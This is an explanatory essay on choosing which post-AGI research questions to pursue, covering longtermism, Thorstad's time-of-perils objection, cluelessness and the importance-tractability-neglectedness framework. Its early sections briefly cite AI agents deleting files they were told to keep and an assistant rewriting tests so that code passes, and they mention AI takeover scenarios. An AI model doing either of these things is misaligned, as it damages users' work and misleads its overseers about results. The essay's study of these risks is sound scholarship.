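# Long-term future frameworks and the choice of which post-AGI questions to work on now

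## What is being prioritised, and by whom?

Long-term prioritisation in AI is the study of which problems and research questions deserve attention first, on the assumption that AI may transform society within years or decades. It concerns what happens once AI systems can do most of the work that people do now, including mental work. The questions include who will hold power, what people will owe to AI systems, and who will get resources that nobody could reach before. Few people study these questions full time. One researcher in the field guessed in 2025 that about 50 people gave them a significant share of their attention, but said the number could easily be off. So few people cannot study every question, so choosing among them has become a research subject of its own.

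A researcher with one year available can't study all four of the following subjects, though each has serious supporters. The first is how to limit AI-assisted seizures of power, through laws and technical checks that would stop a small group from using obedient AI systems in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse. The second is the legal standing of digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have experiences or interests of their own. The third is how states and companies should divide the resources of space. The fourth is the failures of today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and sometimes, for example, delete files they were told to leave alone. Agents are already failing, whereas a rule for dividing the resources of space may not be needed for a long time, even though those resources may in the end matter more than everything on Earth.

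### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people. A firm could give such a system the job of its accountant or its head of research. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as AI more capable than large organisations of humans. An AI better than any single chemist would not qualify under this definition, but one better than a drug company's whole research division, in chemistry and in most other things, might.

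In an intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI and other technology, making progress much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, illustrates this with a century of progress in a decade. At that rate, the 42 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the first atomic bomb would shrink to about four. People disagree about whether to expect anything like this. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, one side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the other, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, expects the gradual growth that earlier technologies brought.

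Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims that people mean it to pursue. A programming assistant that makes a program pass its tests by rewriting the tests is misaligned in a small way. A system that faithfully helps a colonel overthrow the government is aligned with the colonel. Alignment doesn't settle whose aims a system should pursue, which is one reason people who take alignment very seriously still work on other things.

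Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a major moral reason for choosing one action over another; strong longtermism makes them the most important reason. A longtermist choosing a site for nuclear waste gives weight to the people who will live above it in 10,000 years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered plague that kills everyone and a worldwide tyranny that never ends, even though people would survive it. Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent, as they might under a regime whose AI police never age, tire or defect. Some forms of lock-in would be existential catastrophes, but others might be harmless or good, such as a ban on slavery that nobody could ever repeal.

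### Expected value and marginal value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a 2% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 20 lives. Marginal value is the difference one more unit of effort makes, given the effort others already put in.

The two come apart from people's intuitions fairly quickly, and invented numbers are enough to show how. Suppose that a safeguard against AI-assisted coups would be worth 1,000 units of good if governments adopted it in time. Ten people work on it. Their work gives it a 30% chance of adoption, where without them it would have had none, and an eleventh person would raise the chance to 30.5%. Suppose also that a remedy for one common failure of AI agents would be worth 200 units, that nobody works on it, and that one researcher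 would have a 10% chance of finding it and getting it adopted. Her year is then worth:

- on the coup safeguard, 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units;
- on the agent failure, 0.10 × 200 = 20 units.

The newcomer should work on the agents, where she would contribute four times as much as on the safeguard, even though the safeguard is five times as important. The ten people already working on the safeguard have produced an average of 30 units each (0.30 × 1,000 ÷ 10), more than she could produce on either subject, but that average doesn't measure what an eleventh person would add.

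The result is only as reliable as the guess that she would add half a percentage point. If she would add more than two points, the safeguard is the better choice. Nobody can measure her contribution to within a factor of four, so the calculation won't settle the choice. But it shows which guess the choice depends on, which is useful to know before she asks anyone for advice.

### Problems and questions

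A researcher planning the next year of work has to choose a specific question. People often argue about priorities by ranking whole problems, such as misaligned AI, the concentration of power and engineered pandemics, but even a very big problem may contain no question on which work today is worth much.

For example, the danger of a large asteroid impact was about the same in 1850 as it is now. An astronomer in 1850 who worked on better ways to compute orbits would have helped address that danger, whether or not he had impacts in mind. One who designed a device to push an asteroid off course would have wasted his time, since the people who eventually needed the design would have had rockets, computers and far better astronomy. The problem and its stakes were the same for both astronomers, but the value of their work would have differed enormously.

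The value of researching a question now is roughly the stakes of the decision it could inform, times the chance that the answer improves that decision, times the chance that nobody else would have supplied an equally good answer in time. Even when the stakes are huge, the two probabilities can reduce this value to almost nothing. If the stakes are 10,000 units, the chance of improving the decision is 1 in 100, and the chance that the answer would otherwise be missing is 1 in 20, the year of research is worth 5 units, no better than the crowded coup safeguard.

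MacAskill and Moorhouse build *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* around a similar separation. They list ten "grand challenges", among them AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, value lock-in, digital minds and space governance, with "unknown unknowns" as the tenth. In a separate chapter, they consider which of these people can leave to an aligned superintelligence, and look for challenges that arise early and windows of opportunity that close early. A challenge can therefore be on the list without needing work now, but a remote problem may also contain an urgent question. For example, a scheme for sharing out distant galaxies can probably wait, but it may be urgent to study the effect of a space treaty that states might sign in the next few years.

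### Who does the work

Much of this way of thinking took shape at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Its central subject was macrostrategy, which Bostrom describes as the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, writes in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the staff discussed how to set priorities from early on and accepted that they should leave many worthy topics to other people or to the future. In 2006 Bostrom required that a question be open to analysis and that a new insight into it bring a large benefit.

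In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and in practice they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects because a grant paid for them. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. Around 2010 most of them dropped that subject. Sandberg recalls that academics and the public were still interested in it, but its likely impact over the coming years seemed small compared with that of catastrophic risks and AI. This is one of the clearest cases in the field's history of researchers ranking questions by marginal value. The move into AI, however, was partly accidental. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014).

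FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement the Future of Humanity Institute blames its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. (The statement gives one side of the quarrel.)

Forethought, a non-profit company in Oxford, is the nearest thing to a successor. MacAskill and three others started it in mid-2024 and launched it publicly in 2025. Its *About us* page describes its purpose as working out how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, which includes reaching very good futures as well as avoiding catastrophe. Its *Donate* page presents the group as filling a gap left by FHI and two similar teams that no longer exist. Its publications from early 2026 cover a wide range of topics, including a research note on the UN Charter, a study of whether automation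 will cause runaway inequality, and designs for AI tools that help groups reason (Forethought, 2026).

Forethought is small, but it is well funded for a philosophy-heavy research group. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for about 16 if donors gave enough. Under either budget, a year of one person's work costs around $320,000, including overheads and programmes. The group had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 and asked for another $3.9 million to run the larger budget until June 2027.

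It is hard to say what donors get for funding this work. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, Forethought reported that it had raised $5.2 million in twelve months and published more than 20 papers in its first year. It also reported that the careers charity 80,000 Hours had named its research as a main influence on its ranking of the world's problems. A commenter there objected that influence within one research community is no evidence that any risk has fallen. The same commenter criticised the group's model of whether AI research could accelerate itself. Estimates of one key parameter, the return on research effort, run from 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision, and the threshold that decides whether the model predicts an intelligence explosion lies inside that range. This criticism seems fair, though it weakens confidence in the forecast more than it weakens the case for studying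 the question. Forethought itself lists choosing the wrong priorities among its most likely causes of failure, along with being too slow if AGI comes extremely soon.

RAND, the American policy research organisation, has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI and approaches the subject from national security. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn a polarised argument into work on concrete strategies. They name two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI. The first is an arrangement under which people live alongside AI systems and keep meaningful control over their own affairs. The second is a global security order stable enough to let anyone build that arrangement. In their account, each condition depends on the other, which makes it awkward to rank them and address them in order.

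A looser group has formed around a series of workshops on what society might look like after AGI. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues held the first on 14 July 2025. The programme in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* includes one real exchange of arguments. Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, for instance when only two states compete. Someone can make progress on that question in a year. Duvenaud's verdict on the field was that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there", and he feared that the event would make it look as if experts had the situation under control. Ten of the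 13 recorded talks last less than ten minutes, which lends his verdict some support. A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025, and the organisers announced a third for May 2026 in Berkeley. At a separate event in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, the *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, P-AGI asked scientists in general which research stays relevant once AGI is widely available.

Because so few people are involved, it matters how independently they think. A researcher who had joined Forethought six weeks earlier worried in public that the group was something of an echo chamber, with unusual and highly correlated views about how the future will go. A colleague said much the same about its researchers, of whom there were then six. If the errors in *n* people's estimates have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging the estimates is only as accurate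 as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For six people and a correlation of 0.8 (an illustrative figure, since nobody has measured it), that comes to 1.2. An outsider would then learn barely more from the six agreeing than from the view of any one of them.

Forethought's *Careers* page, however, tells applicants that the group has no house views, and its staff trained in fields from physics to history. MacAskill points to disagreements inside the group over how likely an AI takeover is and how much work can wait until later. Those disagreements are real, but most of the people who have them already accept that superintelligence is possible and may well come this century. Premises of that sort are what put space governance or digital minds on the shortlist. One participant in the discussion thought that hiring people who see AI as a normal technology would frustrate everyone,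 and suggested inviting them to visit for a week or so instead.

The funders overlap as well. Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), two organisations that advise donors or make grants, have both recommended Forethought to donors in their networks, and RAND lists Longview and Open Philanthropy among the supporters of its AGI centre. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, but donors do have some influence over which centres exist. One Forethought staff member believed that one aim of its 2025 hiring round was to bring in a wider range of views.

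## Why should the far future guide choices made now?

Rules for dividing up space will matter mainly to people born long after everyone alive today has died. The usual reason for working on them now is longtermism. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make the most careful case for its strong form in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They consider a society or donor free to spend money on any cause, and a graduate choosing a career. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins roughly 100 years from now, and "good" means expected good, given what people know when they choose. The claim is comparative, so it doesn't imply that saving a life today does little good.

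The argument has four premises:

1. In expectation, the future contains an enormous number of lives.
2. A life in 10,000 years matters as much as a life today.
3. Some actions available now would change the far future in a foreseeable direction, and the change would last.
4. Per dollar, the best of these actions have expected benefits many times larger than the best spending on near-term problems.

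### Lives per hundred dollars

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for near-term spending, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They concede that something more speculative might do better, but even a much higher figure would barely affect their conclusion.

The number of future people depends on how long humanity lasts and where it lives. If humanity stays on Earth for 10,000 more centuries, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with 10 billion lives per century, another 10¹⁴ people will live. Settling the Solar System would bring the total to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶. If digital minds are possible and count morally, the three figures become 10¹⁸, 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. The biggest scenarios dominate the expected total, since even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological people adds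 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which they consider too low. For sceptics, they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, which assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds.

| $100 spent on | Lives, if 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
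| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term effect only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For the AI row, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century at 0.1% or more. They guess that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, so $100 would lower it by one part in 10¹². Multiplying this by 10¹⁴ future lives gives 100 lives per $100. The pandemic row is based on an assumed 1 in 22,000 chance of an extinction-level pandemic this century and an assumed cost of $250 billion to cut that chance by a hundredth.

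On the smallest estimate of the future's size, only spending on AI risk still beats spending on bednets, by a factor of 4,000. The AI figure also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers have counted large asteroids, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars reduces AI risk, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They name such cost-effectiveness figures as one of the weakest points in their case. The figures also apply to additional spending as of 2021, when they knew of only one major foundation focused on AI risk, which spent under $30 million a year on it. They aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the long-term future.

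Longtermists can reply that even if no direct way of helping the far future currently does more good than spending the money on antimalarial bednets, a society could still pay for research into which ways work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. To defeat their argument by saying the far future is too hard to influence, a critic has to show that these options fail too.

The premise about lasting change answers an obvious worry, that the effects of an action fade like ripples. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world, once reached, tend to continue for an extremely long time. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligence might be another. (How many other kinds of decision could last that long is a separate dispute.)

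### Which moral assumptions does the argument need?

Greaves and MacAskill first assume total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and then drop that assumption to test whether their argument still holds. Risk aversion doesn't weaken the argument, since most of the proposed spending guards against catastrophes. Giving extra weight to the worst off also changes little.

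Population ethics matters more. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but it isn't worse for the people who would have come later, because they never exist. Someone who holds this view can therefore dismiss most of the asteroid and pandemic rows, but less of the AI row. If a dictator hands power to an AI system built to enforce his ideology for ever, a vast population may exist either way, but the handover affects how well those people live. Preventing this is also worthwhile for someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness, because it would make a bad civilisation less bad.

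It is hard to justify letting the far future guide present choices without assuming that a benefit doesn't count for less merely because it comes later. Economists call discounting for delay alone pure time preference. At a rate of 1% a year, an endless series of equally good years is worth only 100 present years, and the years after the first century contribute about 37 of those. The far future would then be worth less than the near future, however long it lasts. Nearly all moral philosophers who have written on the question reject pure time preference for welfare. Economists are more divided, with 38% of the specialists in one survey favouring a rate of zero.

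The argument may also require acting on very small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill offer a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die without saving anyone. Many people find choosing the gamble fanatical, but rules that avoid it have their own problem. In a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to succeed than the last but with a far bigger prize, such a rule must at some point reject the next gamble, however much bigger its prize. The issue may not arise for a whole society, since a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe for $1 billion is higher than many of the chances people already act on when they put on a seat belt. A donor giving $10,000 to a similar cause might face a chance nearer 1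 in 10 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill are much less confident about that case.

Proponents of letting the far future guide present choices need only claim that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high and nobody has to break a serious moral rule or make an extreme sacrifice, not that people must always do whatever has the best results. Moving a charitable budget from one cause to another meets these conditions. Proponents explicitly reject a reign of terror for the sake of future generations, which would not meet them.

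### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad grants longtermists nearly all of this but disputes the first premise, which concerns the size of the expected future. Many people who think it is important to reduce existential risk also think the risk is very high. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* did much to popularise the subject, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 6. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad shows that these two beliefs are in tension.

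Let each century of human life be worth *v*, and let humanity face the same chance *r* of extinction in every century. People get the value of the first century with probability 1 − *r*, that of the second with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At *r* = 20%, that comes to (0.8/0.2)*v* = 4*v*, or four centuries' worth. Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by 2 percentage points. Survival is worth 5*v* (*v* for this century plus 4*v* for those after it), so the cut is worth 2% of 5*v*, or 0.1*v*. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the cut is worth *fv*.

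The risk *r* cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and even eliminating this century's risk gains only *v*. A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%.

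Thorstad considers several ways the future could be more valuable. In one, the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so the tenth is worth 100 times the first. Cutting this century's risk by 10% would then gain just 4.5*v* if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly 50,000*v* if it is 0.2%. If every century instead has the same value and the risk is 20%, cutting the risk by 10% in every century would gain about 0.56*v*.

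How much this weakens the case depends on what it costs to reduce the risk, which Greaves and MacAskill's figures let us check roughly. A constant risk of 20% leaves about 4 × 10¹⁰ expected future lives, 2,500 times fewer than even their smallest estimate. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, as they assume, $100 gains 0.05 lives, which is twice as good as bednets instead of 4,000 times as good. But a pessimist may attribute half of the 20% to AI. If $1 billion still prevents one AI catastrophe in a hundred, $100 gains 5 lives, 200 times the bednet figure. So the model removes the astronomical numbers but doesn't necessarily put bednets first. The later version of Thorstad's paper, *High risk, low reward*, likewise allows that reducing existential risk may be valuable, just perhaps not astronomically so.

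### The time of perils

The natural reply is that risk won't stay constant. On the time-of-perils hypothesis, humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it, and risk will fall sharply if people survive the next few centuries. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and that the safe period after it is worth *V*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains

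*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*V*.

The first term can never exceed *v*. The second contains the chance that the cut in risk saves humanity this century and that humanity then survives the rest of the dangerous period, multiplied by everything that follows. With *r* = 20% and *f* = 10%, Thorstad obtains these gains:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
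|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

The reply works if the danger is brief and the period after it is very safe. It also partly restores the link between high risk and the high value of reducing it. For a given *N*, the factor *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ rises with *r* until *r* reaches 1/*N*. If the danger lasts two centuries, a higher estimate of the risk, up to 50%, strengthens the case for reducing it.

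Thorstad answers that nobody has given a good reason to expect such a fall. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who gave the period its name, hope that humanity will grow wiser. But even if all nations acted as one, a government that already protects at least 5% of the world's people would protect at most 20 times as many, while the risk would have to fall by a factor of 200, from 20% to 0.1%. Space settlement would help with asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 this century, and a colony on Mars would do little to stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

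Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, societies value extra consumption less as they grow richer and spend more on safety, so risk first rises and then falls. Thorstad objects that the model attributes risk to consumption, whereas pessimists worry about dangers from technology, such as rogue AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth can deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, although every country would like the others to pay for the safety they all share.

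These objections are good, but they don't show that a sharp fall in risk is very unlikely. In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter argued that past risk must have been low because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Anyone who believes that risk is now 20% therefore already accepts one sudden change, and a return to low risk is no stranger than permanent danger. Another commenter replied that risk might just as well oscillate, drift at random or keep rising with technology. The first partly conceded, allowing that such considerations might justify odds of between 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 against a short time of perils.

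Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of the 160*v* case contributes 0.16*v*, more than the 0.1*v* from the constant-risk model. At 1 in 100,000, the contribution almost disappears. Elsewhere, Thorstad imagines a longtermist with that credence, which would shrink a claimed advantage of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁰, and he says that defeating longtermism would take several such reductions together. The table also assumes that every century has the same value. For anyone who thinks that safe centuries would be vastly more populous, the hypothesis would carry substantial weight at a much smaller credence.

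In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks, because he can't settle the matter within one paper. For research on the post-AGI transition, this is his most important sentence, because people who expect superintelligence within decades rely on that possibility. If the danger ended this century and the later risk were 0.01% per century, the lowest value considered, the formula would give a gain of 200*v*. But a risk that low implies an expected million years of survival, and nobody has shown that a world with superintelligence would be so safe.

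### Cluelessness and unawareness

All of these calculations assume that people can tell which actions help. But every action has consequences that nobody can foresee. Even a trip to the shops can delay a driver, which changes when a couple conceives a child and so who lives for the rest of history. In "Cluelessness" (2016), Greaves argued that this simple kind of ignorance is harmless, because the unforeseeable good and bad effects are equally likely on either choice and cancel out in expectation.

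Possible long-run effects don't neatly cancel out when there are definite reasons to expect both good and harm, which Hilary Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Funding AI safety may prevent a disaster, but it may also make AI products easier to sell and so speed up a race between companies. Suppose the evidence permits any probability from 1% to 3% that a grant averts a catastrophe, and any probability from 1% to 3% that it causes one. The net effect could then be anything from a 2-point fall in risk to a 2-point rise. Someone with a precise probability for each outcome can compare funding with refusing, but someone who thinks the evidence supports only the ranges can't rank either option above the other. In "Maximal Cluelessness", Andreas Mogensen extends this argument to ordinary charity. Over centuries, the indirect effects of distributing bednets may far outweigh the saved lives that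 aid workers can count, and they are just as hard to evaluate as the effects of the AI safety grant.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, and that its expected benefit is at least as large as that of bednets under any reasonable range of probabilities, though they are less sure of this for ranges than for single probabilities. This is a judgement about the evidence, and someone who has seen well-meant AI projects speed up AI development may judge differently.

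Unawareness is a more basic problem, because the list of possible outcomes may leave out important ones. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to help the far future by spreading Christianity, by force if necessary, and would never have thought of bringing forward the scientific revolution. Greaves and MacAskill propose adding a catch-all entry for every outcome nobody has thought of, and estimating its value like any other.

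In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) says that nobody can estimate the catch-all, which covers the outcomes that people can describe only vaguely or not at all. He proposes giving each strategy a range of expected values, one for every plausible way of filling in those outcomes. He counts one strategy as better than another only if it has a higher expected value for every way of filling them in. Since so little constrains the possibilities, he argues, strategies will almost never pass that test.

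*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one action to another for its total effect on everyone, people need grounds to expect that an ideally informed version of themselves would give it the higher expected value. Second, they have no such grounds if their picture of the consequences is too coarse. Third, their picture is too coarse when the consequences include superintelligence, space settlement and whatever else lies ahead. It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. This conclusion applies to bednets as well as AI safety, so it gives longtermists no impartial reason to return to global health.

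Critics have attacked every part of the unawareness argument. Some say that unknown effects cancel out, as in the shopping trip example. DiGiovanni replies that ignorance of the direction isn't evidence of balance, and that discovering one new consideration should change people's view of those still undiscovered. Others argue that intuitions about what helps need only be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni doubts even this, because nobody gets feedback on effects across the whole future, and because people trying to improve the future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good plan look bad. According to *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, people might be able to infer an ideal judge's verdict without working through the consequences themselves.

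The most persuasive objection in DiGiovanni's list is that ordinary decisions have the same features. A person choosing a career can't list the outcomes either, yet some choices are plainly better than others. DiGiovanni answers that people may trust their judgement where they understand the mechanisms or have a record of success, but must suspend it where the ranking depends on arbitrary details. This standard is sensible, but it is a matter of degree, and it's hard to see why every question about the long run should fail it. A plan to steer civilisation a million years from now probably fails. The case for a law that makes an AI-assisted coup harder in the next 20 years rests on mechanisms that people understand much better, at least until the law's longer-term effects begin.

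DiGiovanni points out that how someone avoids the argument's conclusion affects what they should do next. People who set aside the effects they are clueless about should probably favour near-term causes. Those who insist on a best guess about everything have to include the strange considerations as well as the convenient ones. Those who think that only cautious steps are still justified, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer, should take those steps and drop more popular projects that rely on arbitrary guesses.

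### What remains without longtermism

Someone can reject the whole argument and still want to study the transition to advanced AI, because a transition within decades would affect people who are already alive. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation can be redone counting only those people. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, lowering its probability by 0.001 percentage points saves 80,000 lives in expectation. For $1 billion, that is 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of the bednet figure. But this uses their deliberately low 0.1% risk. They report that expert estimates usually run from 1% to 10%. At 5%, the median answer in one survey of AI researchers, $100 saves 0.4 lives, 16 times as many as bednets. (Bednets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so the real ratio is somewhat lower.) These figures all rely on the guess that $1 billion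 would cut the risk by a hundredth. Thorstad also allows that some work on existential risk may be justified by its benefits to people alive today.

Other objections to longtermism also leave reasons to work on post-AGI questions now. A person who discounts the future at 1% a year still gives a disaster 15 years away 86% of its weight. On person-affecting views, the harm that a coup or a collapse in wages would do to people alive today still matters. Even someone who has no idea what the total consequences of their actions will be still has ordinary moral reasons to act. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* quotes the philosopher Magnus Vinding's example of a stranger in agony by the road, whom people are right to help even if they don't know whether helping improves the world overall.

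Counting future people changes how problems rank. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. If only people now alive count, the second war is about 1% worse. If everyone who might have followed also counts, it is worse by at least 10¹⁴ lives on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate. Someone who counts the first way has nearly as much reason to prevent the 99% war as to prevent extinction, and will value shelters mostly for the sake of the people who would use them. That person still has reason to work on limiting AI-assisted seizures of power, the failures of today's AI agents and the treatment of any digital minds that exist soon, but not on the ownership of distant galaxies, unless a dispute over it would start a war on Earth.

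## How can one long-term problem be compared with another?

Someone who has settled whether future people count still has to choose between the problems of digital minds, coups and space resources. People mostly use three frameworks to make such choices. With the first, they estimate how much good an extra person or dollar does on a given problem. With the second, they estimate how much of a lasting state of affairs to credit to a single event. With the third, they treat the whole future as a curve and estimate the value of changing it.

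### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Coefficient Giving, first proposed judging problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). In the loose version, a problem deserves attention if it is big, if work on it gets results, and if few people are doing that work. The precise version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* consists of three ratios:

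- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved;
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources;
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar.

When the three factors are multiplied, the percentage solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. This is marginal value again, split into parts that people can estimate one at a time. Suppose solving a problem would be worth 1,000 units, 20 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 10% of it. Each percentage point solved is worth 10 units, and each 1% increase in staff solves 0.1 percentage points. A 21st person increases staff by 5%, so a year of her work is worth 10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5 units.

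Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) suggests that doubling the resources spent on a problem might remove 10% to 100% of the harm where progress is easy, and 1% where it is slow. Because the factors vary so much, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, on which two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores. It has reasonable confidence in a lead of four points, a factor of 100, and treats three or fewer as a close call. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the real gaps are that large, because an extreme score may be a mistake and work on an unpromising problem sometimes proves unexpectedly useful.

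### Why it matters how many people are already at work

It isn't obvious why the number of people already working on a problem should affect what one more can do. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the framework, complains that the percentage increase in resources enters the formula only to cancel out again. That is true, and neglectedness tells people something useful only if returns diminish. The usual assumption is that they diminish logarithmically. If *X* is the percentage of the problem solved, *W* the work done so far and *a* a constant, then

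*X* = *a* ln *W* + constant, so one more unit of work adds about *a*/*W*.

If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of the work, *W*, solves the same additional share of the problem, *a* ln 2, or about 0.69*a*. In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the framework's tractability as the progress made per proportional increase in work, and its neglectedness as 1/*W*. By these definitions, tractability equals *a* at every stage, so crowding reduces the value of further work only through neglectedness. Raising *W* from 10 to 1,000 makes the next unit of work a hundredth as valuable.

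Returns to clearing a yard full of rubbish are closer to linear, because the hundredth load takes about as much work as the first. The formula still gives the right answer, but only because measured tractability rises in proportion to *W* and exactly offsets the fall in neglectedness. Anyone who lowers the yard's neglectedness score without raising its tractability score to match will underestimate the value of more work.

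Cotton-Barratt argues that research has roughly logarithmic returns because the problems within a field vary widely in difficulty. For example, a field might have ten problems that take a week each, ten that take ten weeks and ten that take a hundred, all equally useful to solve. Researchers who start with the easiest solve the first ten in 10 weeks of work, the next ten in another 100 weeks and the last ten in another 1,000, so each tenfold increase in total work brings roughly the same benefit. The argument assumes that difficulty varies fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If nobody knows which problems are easy and people work on all of them at once, returns fall somewhat more slowly. In one of his models, doubling the total work from 1,000 to 2,000 units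 cut the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns.

The evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive. If returns are logarithmic and funding grows exponentially, output should grow linearly. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt finds it in American drug approvals, though he acknowledges that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not fully explain it there. He also expects returns to stop following the logarithmic rule at the beginning and end of a field. Roland Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones.

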